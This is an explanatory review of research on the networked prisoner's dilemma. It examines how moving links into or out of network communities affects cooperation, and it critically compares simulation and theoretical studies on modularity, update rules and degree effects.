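# Community structure and cooperation in the networked prisoner's dilemma: what happens when links are moved into or out of communities

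## The game, the networks and the question

The networked prisoner's dilemma is a model in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy or inherit successful ones. Each player sits at a node of a network and plays the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, the players it is linked to. Now and then it copies the strategy of a neighbour who has done well. Biologists, economists and physicists have used the model for more than thirty years to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each do better by cheating.

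Many social networks fall into communities, groups of people with many links among themselves and few to everyone else. The question is whether cooperation rises or falls when a designer replaces some links inside communities with the same number of links between communities. Published answers conflict, partly because the set-ups differ. These differences are easy to miss because researchers use the same words for quite different models.

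### The game in two notations

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a payoff R. If both defect, each receives P. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector receives T (the "temptation") and the cooperator receives S. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but two defectors receive less than two cooperators.

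Researchers who run simulations mostly set R = 1 and S = P = 0 and vary only T, usually between 1 and 2. Many of their papers write b for this T, which is different from the b below. Theorists tend to use the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither.

| Own choice, other's choice | Temptation notation | Donation game |
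|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | b − c |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −c |
| Defect, cooperate | T | b |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 |

The donation game and the temptation version are closely related but different games. Dividing the donation payoffs by b − c sets mutual cooperation to 1 and the temptation to b/(b − c). A benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 then corresponds to T = 1.5, but a cooperator who meets a defector gets −0.5, compared with 0 in the temptation version. The temptation version is therefore milder. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls it the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector has nothing to lose by cooperating. According to the review, it behaves much like the strict game on a lattice, at least when the strict game's penalty is small.

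### Why defection wins when everyone meets everyone

The standard point of comparison is the well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) treats it as a special case, the complete network, in which everybody is linked to everybody else.

Let x be the share of cooperators. In the temptation notation a cooperator earns x per encounter on average and a defector earns T times x. The usual equation for an infinite population, the replicator equation, makes the growth of x proportional to the difference between these two payoffs:

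dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − Tx) = −(T − 1)x²(1 − x)

For any T above 1 this is negative until no cooperators remain. The donation game gives the same result. In a population of 100 with 50 cooperators, b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator earns about 0.48 per encounter and a defector about 1.52. Everyone receives b from the same group of cooperators, but only cooperators lose c. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated a complete network of players and got full defection in the prisoner's dilemma, as the equation predicts.

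### Play on a network

On a network, a player's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its own neighbours, which can differ a lot from one player to the next. With T as the only parameter, a cooperator earns more than a defector with the same number of neighbours when the cooperator's share of cooperating neighbours is more than T times the defector's. Cooperators can therefore survive if they are linked to each other.

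Martin Nowak and Robert May showed this in 1992 with a simple model, which May describes in *Necessity and Chance*. Players on a square grid have no memory and either always cooperate or always defect. Each plays with its eight neighbours and with itself. Each site then takes the strategy of the highest scorer among its owner and neighbours. May regards a site as a group holding territory, and reports that the results hold without self-play.

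The outcome depends on T. In a 2 × 2 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator scores 4, one point from itself and three from its companions. The highest-scoring defector beside the block touches two cooperators and scores 2T, so the block grows if T is below 2. In a 2 × 2 block of defectors surrounded by cooperators, each defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T, while a nearby cooperator that touches no defectors scores 9. This block grows only if 5T exceeds 9, which means T must be above 1.8.

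Between 1.8 and 2, blocks of cooperators and blocks of defectors can both grow, and they keep expanding into each other and breaking up. The share of cooperators stays around 0.318 for almost any starting mix. May derives the formula 12 ln 2 − 8 for this number from the growth of a symmetrical pattern that starts with one defector, but says nobody knew why it also fits the irregular patterns. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) still starts from this constant formation and breakup of clusters.

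Clusters of cooperators need more than a small number of neighbours per player. Roca and colleagues compared lattices with random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. They found a real difference only where the lattice contains many triangles, meaning that a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. A square lattice with eight neighbours per player has many triangles. One with four has none, and it did about as well as a random network. They explain the mechanism using a related coordination game. In a network with many triangles, a player who has just copied a cooperator also has links to some of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours, so the cluster can spread.

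This bears directly on communities, because a densely linked group is full of triangles. Moving links out of it breaks them.

### Communities and modularity

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, in *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks*, describe communities as parts of a network with dense connections inside and sparser ones between them. The share of links that lie inside communities cannot by itself measure how strongly a network divides in this way, since putting the whole network into a single community would give a share of 100 per cent.

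Newman and Girvan solved the problem in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* by subtracting what chance would produce. Their measure, modularity, is

Q = Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

where the sum runs over the communities, eᵢ is the share of all links that lie inside community i, and aᵢ is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. (Every link has two ends.) If link ends paired up without regard to community, the chance that both ends of a link fell in community i would be aᵢ × aᵢ, hence the square. Q is 0 when the division does no better than chance, and 1 is its upper limit. Networks with strong communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

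*Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) points out that, of two networks with the same type of community structure, the larger one has the higher Q. Comparing Q across papers that use networks of different sizes is therefore risky. Comparing it before and after moving a few links in one network is much safer, because the numbers of players and links do not change.

As an example, suppose eight players form two groups, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. At the start, each player is linked to the three others in their group and to nobody in the other group, which makes 12 links in total. Each group has half of the links and half of the link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5.

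If we now delete the links A1–A2 and B1–B2 and add A1–B1 and A2–B2, each of the four players loses one neighbour and gains one. This is a degree-preserving swap, because every player's degree, its number of neighbours, stays at three. The total number of links also stays at 12. Making the same swap with A3–A4 and B3–B4, adding A3–B3 and A4–B4, turns the network into a cube, with the A players on one face and the B players on the opposite face.

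| Network | Links inside | Links between | Neighbours per player | Q | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 8 |
| After one swap | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 4 |
| After two swaps (cube) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.17 | 0 |

Because degrees do not change, the chance term of Q stays at 0.5, and each swap lowers Q by exactly 2/12 (two of the twelve links). The triangles disappear at the same time. A change in cooperation after such a swap could therefore come from weaker communities or from the loss of triangles, and we cannot separate the two effects in a network this small.

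The cube also shows that a positive Q need not mean much in a tiny network. It has three pairs of opposite faces, and splitting the players along any of them gives the same 0.17. All its links occupy equivalent positions, so only history marks four of them as the links "between". (In the theory for weak selection, the one-swap network and the cube also share the same threshold for cooperation, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 9.)

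Lozano and colleagues used this kind of operation on a large scale in two real social networks, one of e-mail traffic at a Spanish university and one of users who vouch for each other's encryption keys. They repeatedly picked two people at random and had them swap one neighbour each, which dissolved the communities but left everyone with the same number of neighbours as before.

### How players change strategy

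Every study in this field needs an update rule, which sets how a player decides whom to copy. Most of the results on communities use one of three rules.

In the simplest update rule, each player copies the strategy of the neighbour with the highest payoff, provided that payoff is higher than its own. The rule is deterministic, except perhaps in breaking ties. Nowak and May used it, as did Lozano and colleagues.

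Under a gentler rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Chen, Fu and Wang use this rule in *Prisoner's Dilemma on community networks*. They divide the gap by T times the larger of the two players' degrees so that the probability never exceeds 1. Suppose T = 1.5, a cooperator earned 1 and the defector it picks earned 3. If both have three neighbours, the probability of copying is 2/4.5, or 44 per cent. If the defector earned the same 3 from thirty neighbours, the probability is about 4 per cent.

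Death–birth updating comes from biology. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) define it as a process in which a random player dies and its neighbours then compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to their fitness. Nowak and colleagues point out that the rule can equally describe learning, where a random player gives up its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies, favouring those with higher payoffs. The player's own payoff does not affect the outcome, so a defector with a high payoff is as likely to reconsider as anyone else.

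*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (Meng and Masuda, 2022) sets fitness to 1 + η × payoff, where η is the strength of selection, or how much the game matters relative to everything else that affects fitness. It illustrates death–birth updating with a player who has three neighbours, two cooperators with a payoff of b/2 − c each and a defector with 2b/3. If b = 4 and c = 1, the defector's strategy takes over the player's site with probability 33.7 per cent when η = 0.01, barely above the one third expected by chance, and 48 per cent when η = 1. Nearly all exact theory depends on weak selection, as in the first case, whereas most simulations use rules under which payoffs have a large effect on which strategies spread.

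Papers also differ in how they combine a player's payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues add them up over all neighbours, whereas Meng and Masuda take the average. This choice only rescales η when every player has the same degree, but when some players are hubs, with far more neighbours than most, adding up gives them a large income just because they have more neighbours.

The result can depend on the update rule. May reported that the 1992 findings still held when he and Nowak added chance to the copying. Roca and colleagues, who covered a much wider range of payoffs, found that lattices significantly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when players copied their best-scoring neighbour.

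### What counts as more cooperation

Simulation studies report the cooperation level, the long-run share of players who cooperate. Roca and colleagues started 10,000 players with half of them cooperating, ran 10,000 rounds, averaged the share of cooperators over the last tenth of the rounds, and repeated this 100 times for each game. Chen and colleagues used a similar method with 6,000 players. Roca and colleagues rejected an earlier study because it stopped after 48 rounds, and populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle.

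Theorists instead use the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at a random node among defectors, spreads its strategy to everyone. All players eventually have the same strategy if nobody changes strategy spontaneously. If payoffs had no influence, the fixation probability would be 1/N for N players, so theorists say that selection favours cooperation when the probability exceeds 1/N. The benefit-to-cost ratio at which this happens is the threshold ratio, (b/c)*, and a lower threshold is better for cooperation. The measure makes sense only on a connected network. In the two separate groups of the eight-player example, a lone cooperator can never take over because its strategy has no path to the other group.

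The two measures, fixation probability and cooperation level, can give different results. In a population of 100, a fixation probability of 0.0105 counts as "favoured", although the cooperators die out in almost 99 runs of 100. A high cooperation level may reflect a long coexistence of both strategies, with neither taking over. When one paper reports that a change to the network helps cooperation and another reports no effect, they may have measured different things.

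### Three operations on links

The phrase "reducing links inside communities" can refer to several different things. The eight-player network after one swap, with 10 links inside and 2 between, makes the differences concrete:

| Operation | Links inside | Links between | Average number of neighbours | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Cut an inside link, no replacement | 9 | 2 | 2.75 | 0.31 |
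| Cut a between link, no replacement | 10 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.41 |
| Move an inside link to a place between | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |

Only moving links, with the total number fixed, answers the designer's question. The two cuts push Q in opposite directions, but both leave fewer links, which may matter far more. Meng and Masuda removed single links from many networks and found that the threshold ratio fell in a majority of cases, and that it tended to rise when they added one. An experimenter who cuts links inside communities without replacing them and sees cooperation rise may therefore have learned only that fewer links help, which doesn't justify adding links elsewhere.

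Moving a link keeps the total number of links fixed but changes some players' degrees. For example, deleting A3–A4 and adding A3–B3 leaves A4 with two neighbours and B3 with four. A swap combines two moves so that every player's degree stays the same. Studies that fix the total number of links therefore differ in whether they also hold each player's degree constant. If they let degrees drift, a change in cooperation may be due to the creation or loss of hubs rather than to the change in community structure.

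Researchers have published three answers to the designer's question. In the best-known result where the total number of links is fixed, Chen and colleagues found that cooperation does better with fewer links between communities, so moving links out would reduce it. Other simulations show cooperation rising as links move out, up to a point, and then falling. For regular networks, where all players have the same number of neighbours, exact theory gives a threshold ratio under death–birth updating and weak selection that depends only on the number of players and the number of neighbours. Moving links therefore doesn't change the threshold as long as the network stays regular and connected.

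## The case for keeping links inside communities

The best-known evidence for keeping links inside communities comes from the simulations that Chen and colleagues published in 2007.

### How the networks grow

Chen and colleagues generated new networks from a model with two adjustable parameters, m and n, rather than moving links within one network. They then compared cooperation across the different kinds of network.

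The network begins with M communities of m₀ players, and the players within each community are all linked to one another. One player in each community is also linked to the corresponding player in every other community. New players then arrive one at a time. Each joins a random community and links to m players already there and n players in other communities, where n ≤ m ≤ m₀.

Within a community, a newcomer's chance of linking to a player is proportional to the number of neighbours that player already has, so a player with 40 neighbours is ten times as likely to gain a link as one with 4. This rule, called preferential attachment, gives early players a growing advantage. It produces a scale-free network, in which degree (a player's number of neighbours) follows a power law. Most players have a few neighbours, and a small number of hubs have a great many.

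Chen and colleagues ran the temptation game on these networks with T between 1 and 2 and 6,000 players in three communities of equal size. Each player began as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. In every generation, players added up their payoffs from all their neighbours, then simultaneously updated their strategies under the gentler rule of copying one random neighbour who earned more. Each run lasted more than 11,000 generations, and the cooperation level is the average over the last 1,000. Each plotted point averages 40 runs with different networks and starting strategies.

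### The same total in different places

Every newcomer brings m + n links, so the total depends on the sum of m and n and not on the split between them. If t players join after the start, the network has

[M m₀(m₀ − 1) + M(M − 1)]/2 + (m + n)t

links. The first term counts the links that exist at the start. With three communities and four starting players in each, it comes to 21 links, 18 inside communities and 3 between them. Another 5,988 players must join to bring the population to 6,000. If m + n = 4, the total is 21 + 4 × 5,988 = 23,973 links, or about eight neighbours per player. The recipe then allows three versions:

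| m (inside) | n (between) | Links inside | Links between | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 23,970 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 17,982 | 5,991 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 11,994 | 11,979 | 0.17 |

(Each community has about a third of all link ends, so Q here is the share of links inside communities minus one third.)

Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison at average degrees of 4, 6, 8 and 12. At each degree, a higher ratio of m to n gave more cooperation over a large range of T, and n = 0 gave the most. A designer who can move links but not add any should therefore move them from between communities to inside them.

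The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the split between m and n hardly affects how many neighbours players have. Suppose the network currently has E link ends and a player has k of them. If the communities are equally large, the player can expect (m + n) × k/E new links from the next newcomer, whatever the split. All three versions in the table should therefore have hubs of roughly the same size. But Chen and colleagues did not hold each player's degree fixed. Averaging over 40 runs evens out chance differences between networks, but it cannot remove systematic differences in which hubs are neighbours or in how many triangles there are. Wu, Rong and Yang (2014), in *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection*, made a stricter comparison in which every player keeps its degree, and also found that communities help when payoffs strongly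 influence copying.

The range of networks is limited at both ends. Since n never exceeds m, at least half of the links always lie inside communities, compared with the third that chance would put there. Even the most mixed network therefore still has communities, so the experiment does not show what happens when they dissolve completely.

At the other end, with n = 0, only three links connect the communities, so the network is nearly three separate scale-free networks of 2,000 players each. Every community also started with plenty of cooperators, so cooperation never needed to spread from one community to another. The experiment therefore tests whether cooperation can survive inside communities, but not whether it can spread from one cooperative community to the rest, where it would have only three links to spread through.

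### A conclusion that is easy to misread

Chen and colleagues ran two more experiments. Cooperation fell when they raised m with n fixed at 1, and it also fell when they raised n with m fixed at 3. They concluded that "reducing inner-community and inter-community links can promote cooperation".

The fixed-total experiment supports moving links from between communities to inside them, but the first half of that phrase, read alone, could easily suggest the opposite, especially as "inner-community" and "inter-community" look so alike. The phrase is based on the two experiments in which the total number of links changes. Each step up in m or n adds nearly 6,000 links. With m = 3 and three starting players per community, going from n = 0 to n = 3 almost exactly doubles the total, from 17,985 links to 35,958. Those runs show that cooperation is higher in networks with fewer links, which agrees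 with Ohtsuki and colleagues' theoretical result that cooperation spreads more easily when players have fewer neighbours. They don't show where a fixed number of links should go. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues mention only the reduction of links between communities when they discuss an unchanged total.

In the experiment that raised m alone, going from m = 3 to m = 4 with n = 1 raises the share of links inside communities from 75 to 80 per cent and the average number of neighbours from eight to ten. According to the fixed-total result, the larger share inside should help cooperation. Cooperation fell as m rose, so the harm from the extra links must have been larger than this benefit.

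*Cooperation Based on Double-Degree-Preference Community Network in Social Dilemma*, from the journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also reports that cooperation falls as the connections between communities become denser. It uses a prisoner's dilemma with summed payoffs, on networks in which well-connected players attract links. If the extra connections are added to the existing links, however, this matches the experiment in which Chen and colleagues raised n alone, and the higher total number of links could be the whole cause of the drop. Cooperation was also clearly lower when players could change their links during the game than when the network stayed fixed.

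### Why links between communities might hurt

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, one about hubs and one about loops.

The explanation about hubs starts from earlier findings that cooperation does well when hubs are directly linked. The three players who hold the original links between communities have a head start, so they should grow into the largest hubs of their communities. Chen and colleagues found that they always did when the average degree was small. At higher m or n, other early players sometimes overtook them, and the original links then no longer joined the largest hubs. Two starting players in different communities who are not linked at the start never become linked, because only newcomers make links.

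Apart from that check, Chen and colleagues report no measurements for either explanation. They do not report a run with the three original links removed, which would have shown directly how much those links matter.

The explanation about hubs accounts for the effect of the number of links better than the effect of their placement. The version with n = 0 has only three links between communities, so at most three can directly join hubs of different communities. The other versions begin with the same three links, and their early newcomers, many of whom become hubs themselves, then add more. If direct links between hubs of different communities mattered most, n = 0 should have no advantage, yet it did best. Hubs may still make good bridges, since *Establishing social cooperation* reports very robust cooperation in networks of small communities where hubs supply most of the links between them.

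Chen and colleagues explain the fixed-total result using loops, which are paths along links that lead back to the starting player. They argue that a link inside a community tends to close a loop, while a link between communities usually doesn't, because the two players have few other connections. Moving links out of communities would therefore leave fewer loops, and they believe loops help cooperation.

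This can't be quite right as a statement about all loops. A connected network with N players and L links always has L − N + 1 independent loops (the basic ones from which all the others can be built). All three versions in the table therefore have 23,973 − 6,000 + 1 = 17,974, and moving a link doesn't change that number as long as the network stays connected.

Moving a link can change the length of the loops. A newcomer who links to two players closes a triangle if those two are already neighbours, which is more likely if they belong to the same community. So the argument is plausible for short loops, and it would agree with Roca and colleagues' finding that triangles help clusters of cooperators spread. But Chen and colleagues report no count of loops of any length, so it remains a conjecture.

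Their theoretical support for it is also weak. They call loops and circulations "amplifier structures" and cite a 2005 theory by Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak. In that theory, a circulation is a network in which every player has as much influence on others as others have on it, and a mutant with a fixed advantage is exactly as likely to take over there as in a well-mixed population. The amplifiers are instead star-like networks, where a few central players connect many others.

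### Comparing networks with different modularity

Marcoux and Lusseau (2012), in *Network modularity promotes cooperation*, simulated the two-person prisoner's dilemma on social networks with weak and strong communities. They found that modularity favours cooperation by shaping who interacts with whom, without any need for reputation, punishment or kinship. They described the question as unstudied, although Chen and colleagues had published their simulations five years earlier.

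Comparisons between networks with different modularity are hard to interpret when the networks also differ in their number of links, as they do in Gianetto and Heydari (2015), *Network Modularity is essential for evolution of cooperation under uncertainty*. The study covers 21 networks, most with 24 players. Neighbours play 50 rounds with each other, and a strategy consists of three probabilities: of cooperating in the first round ("trust"), after the other player cooperated ("reciprocity") and after the other player defected ("forgiveness"). Of the network properties analysed, modularity (Q) was the most closely associated with cooperation. Players were about 2.4 times as likely to forgive in a scale-free network with Q = 0.6 as in a fully connected network (Q = 0).

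But the fully linked network has 276 links, while a simple ring in the same set has 24. The ring has no communities in the ordinary sense, but cutting it into four arcs of six players leaves 20 of its 24 links inside arcs. This gives a modularity of Q = 20/24 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.58, nearly as high as the scale-free network's. In small, sparse networks, Q can be high just because there are few links to cut. Modularity and average degree were strongly negatively correlated across the 21 networks, so the modular networks were mostly the sparse ones, and the benefit could come from having fewer neighbours.

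Gianetto and Heydari also derive a condition for communities to protect cooperation, using a simpler model with pure cooperators and defectors. Consider a player at the edge of a community, with k_in neighbours inside and k_out neighbours outside. If the community cooperates and the outsiders defect, the edge player earns k_in. A defecting neighbour with k_j neighbours earns at most T × k_j, so the edge player is safe if

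k_in > T × k_j

Now suppose that the community defects and the outsiders cooperate. The edge player earns T × k_out. It has a chance of switching to cooperation only if a cooperating neighbour outside earns more, and that neighbour can earn at most k_j − 1. So T × k_out must be less than k_j − 1. Putting the two conditions together gives

k_in > T² × k_out + T

With T = 1.5 and two links to outsiders, a player would need at least seven links inside its community. A greater temptation T requires a larger share of links to be inside communities.

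The first condition is very demanding, which weakens the apparent support for keeping links inside communities. If all players have the same number of neighbours, an edge player's k_in is always smaller than k_j, so the condition can never hold. It can't be necessary for cooperation, because cooperators survive on regular lattices. It holds only where edge players have more neighbours than the defectors next to them, so it depends on hubs at least as much as on communities.

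A later study, *Sparse cliques trump scale-free networks in coordination and competition* (Gianetto and Heydari, 2016), systematically altered network structure. Modularity improved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, again with strategies that react to the other player's past moves. It didn't improve cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's choice.

### Communities as shelter

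Communities might also protect cooperators by keeping help away from defectors. Van Doorn and Taborsky (2011) analysed this in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks*, using a pay-it-forward game rather than the standard networked prisoner's dilemma. A player who receives help passes help on to a random neighbour, at a cost c to itself and a benefit b to the neighbour. The chain continues until it reaches a defector, who accepts the help but passes none on.

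A helper profits if the chain comes back to it often enough before it ends. If the chain returns r times on average, selection favours helping when

c < b × r/(r + 1)

If the average number of returns, r, is one, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. In a modular network, a chain that starts among helpers tends to stay in their community for longer before it reaches a defector, so r is larger. This advantage doesn't depend on players copying their neighbours, because in the model each new generation takes up random positions in the network.

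In this model, keeping links inside communities mainly helps preserve cooperation once helpers are already common. In a network of 62 bottlenose dolphins, with a benefit five times the cost, helpers had to make up 71 per cent of the population before selection favoured them. When helpers are rare, the chance of getting help back depends on the average number of neighbours, so cooperation gets started more easily when individuals have fewer links.

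The most recent work on this side, Pires and Broom's *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* (2026), studies movement. Each individual shares a home place with the rest of its community and can visit neighbouring places. An individual whose home has d neighbouring places is at home with probability h/(h + d), where h measures how strongly it prefers home. With h = 8 and two neighbouring places, it spends 80 per cent of its time at home and 10 per cent at each of the others. Everyone who is in the same place at the same time plays a group game. More time with outsiders therefore means less time with one's own community, much as moving a link out of a community replaces an inside connection with an outside one.

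In one of Pires and Broom's games, each cooperator pays a cost K to produce a benefit V, which the other members of the group share equally. In a group of two, this is the donation game. Cooperation never evolves in this game when the population mixes completely, but it can when communities hardly mix, at least under death–birth updating. Pires and Broom calculated fixation probabilities for 12 individuals in six communities of two, with V twice as large as K. As individuals spent more time away from home, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over fell to zero. Smaller communities favoured cooperation more. When mixing is rare, the benefit must exceed the cost for six communities of two, but it must exceed 2.5 times the cost for four communities of three.

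Mixing harms cooperation partly through group size. When individuals wander freely, their groups have one more member on average, and larger groups make cooperation harder in most of these games. Pires and Broom therefore also compared populations with the same average group size. Their formulas can be applied to a game in which cooperators get a share of the benefits they produce. If the average group has three members and the population is large, cooperation needs a ratio of V to K above about 2.3 in a completely mixed population. In isolated communities, the ratio must exceed only 1.5 under death–birth updating, but 3 under birth–death updating, where individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and their offspring then replace others. Above 3, a cooperator in a group of three gets back more than it contributes, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

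## The case for moving links out of communities

Chen and colleagues did not test whether cooperation can spread from one community to another, and links between communities could matter more for that spread. For example, if a community has lost its cooperators, cooperation can return only through a link from outside. Jiang and Perc (2013) simulated this kind of spread between two groups in *Spreading of cooperative behaviour across interdependent groups*. They also moved links within a network instead of growing a new network for each comparison, so their study is the closest test of what a designer would gain by replacing links inside communities with links between them.

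### One moved link per player

The two groups, A and B, are equally large and start with no links between them. Each member of B starts with six neighbours, the nearest players in a regular arrangement. Members of A have four neighbours on average, and Jiang and Perc tried three arrangements for them: regular, random, in which each player has four randomly chosen neighbours, and scale-free, which has hubs.

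Each member of B then gets one chance to move a link. With probability p, it cuts one of its links inside B and links to a random member of A instead. No player in either group may have more than one link to the other group. The links stay fixed once the game begins.

The total number of links never changes. With 1,000 players in each group, it is always 5,000:

| p | Links inside | Links between | Average neighbours in B | Average neighbours in A | Q |
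|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 4,800 | 200 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 4,400 | 600 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.30 |

Each player plays the temptation game with all its neighbours and can copy neighbours in either group. Half the players cooperate at the start. Jiang and Perc used the same copying rule as Chen and colleagues, except that players update one at a time, so the rule is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree.

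At T = 1.18, the cooperation level across both groups rises with p, peaks and then falls for every arrangement of A. The gain over two separate groups is largest when A is regular and smaller when A is random. It is slight when A is scale-free, because the hubs in A already support a lot of cooperation.

The result also depends on the temptation, T. When A is regular, the peak appears only if T is above about 1.15. Below that, moving links mostly lowers cooperation. When A is random, almost every T has a best value of p, which falls as T rises. When A is scale-free, p makes little difference at any T. Jiang and Perc conclude that links between groups bring significant gains only when conditions are harsh and separate groups can hardly hold off defectors.

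### Why there might be a best number of links

Jiang and Perc's explanation is that cooperation cannot spread from one group to the other when there are too few links between them, and that with too many links the groups behave like one population, so a collapse of cooperation in one lowers cooperation in the other.

The second part is doubtful in their own simulation. They describe the groups at p = 1 as effectively one, but four-fifths of the links are still inside the groups, and Q is 0.30. If the groups had merged into one random network, about half of the links would run between them. Cooperation therefore starts to fall while the communities are still fairly strong.

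The first part has better support. Players with a link to the other group cooperated more often than players without one. These links are assigned at random, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment on the effect of having one. It is least confounded in B, where a player who moves a link keeps the same number of neighbours. In A, a player who receives a link gains a neighbour, which could also affect its behaviour.

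Jiang and Perc also checked whether links between groups tend to join two cooperators. They set each link's value V to 1 if it joins two cooperators, 0 if it joins two defectors and 0.5 if it joins one of each. With A random and T = 1.18, the average V was higher for links between groups than for links inside them, especially at low and intermediate p. They concluded that links between groups are more likely than links inside them to connect two cooperators, and pointed to a similar pattern in a field study of Hadza hunter-gatherers.

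But the average of V cannot show whether cooperators are linked to each other. Jiang and Perc would have had to count the linked pairs of cooperators separately. The average is the share of link ends that cooperators hold, so it is 0.5 for ten links that each join a cooperator to a defector, and also for five links between cooperators plus five between defectors. Since no player has more than one link to the other group, the average V of the links between groups equals the share of cooperators among the players who have them. So it only repeats the earlier finding that these players cooperate more.

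Another of their measurements doesn't have this problem. At p = 0.15, they compared players who had the same number of cooperating neighbours. Those with a link to the other group were more likely to cooperate in the next round, particularly if they had one to four cooperating neighbours. This could still partly reflect the players' current behaviour, because a player who cooperates now is more likely to cooperate in the next round.

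### Thinner in one group, denser in the other

Moving a link removes a neighbour from a player in B and adds one to a player in A. The average number of neighbours therefore falls from 6 to 6 − p in B and rises from 4 to 4 + p in A. Either change could affect cooperation, whether or not the new links cross between communities.

Jiang and Perc acknowledge that most of the rise and fall comes from B, and they attribute it to the thinning of B's links. In earlier simulations, cooperation had also peaked when an intermediate number of players was removed from a lattice. In A, cooperation rises with p when the group is regular and rises slightly when it is random. They attribute this rise to the new links, which make the numbers of neighbours more unequal, but they consider the thinning of B the stronger effect.

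The thinning of B seriously weakens the result as a case for moving links. Cooperation spreads more easily when players have fewer neighbours, so B might do better just because its members have lost links, wherever those links went.

The rise in A is harder to explain, because A's players gain neighbours, which should make cooperation more difficult. Inequality in the number of neighbours cannot fully explain it either. If A is regular, this inequality is greatest at p = 0.5, when half of its members have five neighbours and half have four, and disappears at p = 1, when everyone has five. Any rise in A beyond p = 0.5 must therefore have another cause, and contact with cooperators in B is the obvious candidate.

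Two more experiments would separate these effects. One would cut the same links in B without replacing them. If cooperation in B still peaked, thinning would be enough to explain the peak. The other would use degree-preserving swaps between A and B, so that only the position of the links changed. Jiang and Perc report neither. Their conclusions held when they exchanged the arrangements of A and B or varied the number of neighbours, but in every version one group still loses neighbours and the other gains them.

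Jiang and Perc's simulation also conflicts less with Chen and colleagues' result than it seems to. Both studies include networks in which a small share of the links run between communities, up to 20 per cent for Jiang and Perc and 25 per cent in the first step of Chen and colleagues' comparison. But all of Chen and colleagues' networks are scale-free, and Jiang and Perc found almost no benefit from links between the groups when group A was scale-free. The simulation's evidence for moving links out therefore comes mainly from networks without hubs.

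Other simulations also report the most cooperation at an intermediate amount of contact, but under different conditions. In *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc found the most cooperation on two square lattices when about half of the players had an external link, but these links were added to the existing ones. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) describes a two-layer model in which players create such links themselves, and about half of them end up with one. In Tang, Wang and Li's *Moderate Intra-Group Bias Maximizes Cooperation on Interdependent Populations* (2014), players can switch partners, and cooperation is highest when they moderately prefer their own group.

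### Shared neighbours

A second argument for moving links out of communities is that dense communities are themselves bad for cooperation, because their members have too many neighbours in common. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2014) make this argument most directly in *Community structure inhibits cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*.

Two players have a common neighbour when both are linked to the same third player. Wu, Hou and colleagues defined a "common neighbour coefficient" to describe this overlap across a whole network, and found significantly more cooperation in networks with a smaller coefficient. Community networks usually had a larger coefficient than random networks with the same numbers of players and links, so the researchers concluded that community structure usually inhibits cooperation.

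Wu, Rong and Yang objected that the community network in this comparison was just two random networks joined by a few links, and so a poor model of real social systems. The network does have communities by the usual definition, so the objection concerns how far the result generalises. It is a strong objection because linked players in a random group share very few neighbours. If 1,000 players have six neighbours each on average, two linked players share about 6²/1,000 = 0.036 neighbours in a single random network, and about 0.072 if the same links form two random groups of 500. In a real circle of friends, two people may have most of their friends in common.

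Wu, Rong and Yang's simulations give some support to moving links out, but only in one set of conditions. They compared a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers with a version in which degree-preserving swaps had largely dissolved the communities. When payoffs had little influence on copying and the more active scientists played more often, cooperation was more likely to take over the network without communities. They suggest that communities can confine cooperation and stop it spreading. When they picked players at random instead, the two networks gave nearly the same result.

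Liu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on highly clustered community networks*, tested overlap in networks where all players have similar numbers of neighbours, which rules out hubs as an explanation. They varied the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, and found that more clustering lowered cooperation at every value of the payoff parameter. Larger communities also had less cooperation, and their cooperators died out at a lower value of that parameter. Two members of the team, Chen and Wang, also worked on the 2007 study whose results supported keeping links inside communities.

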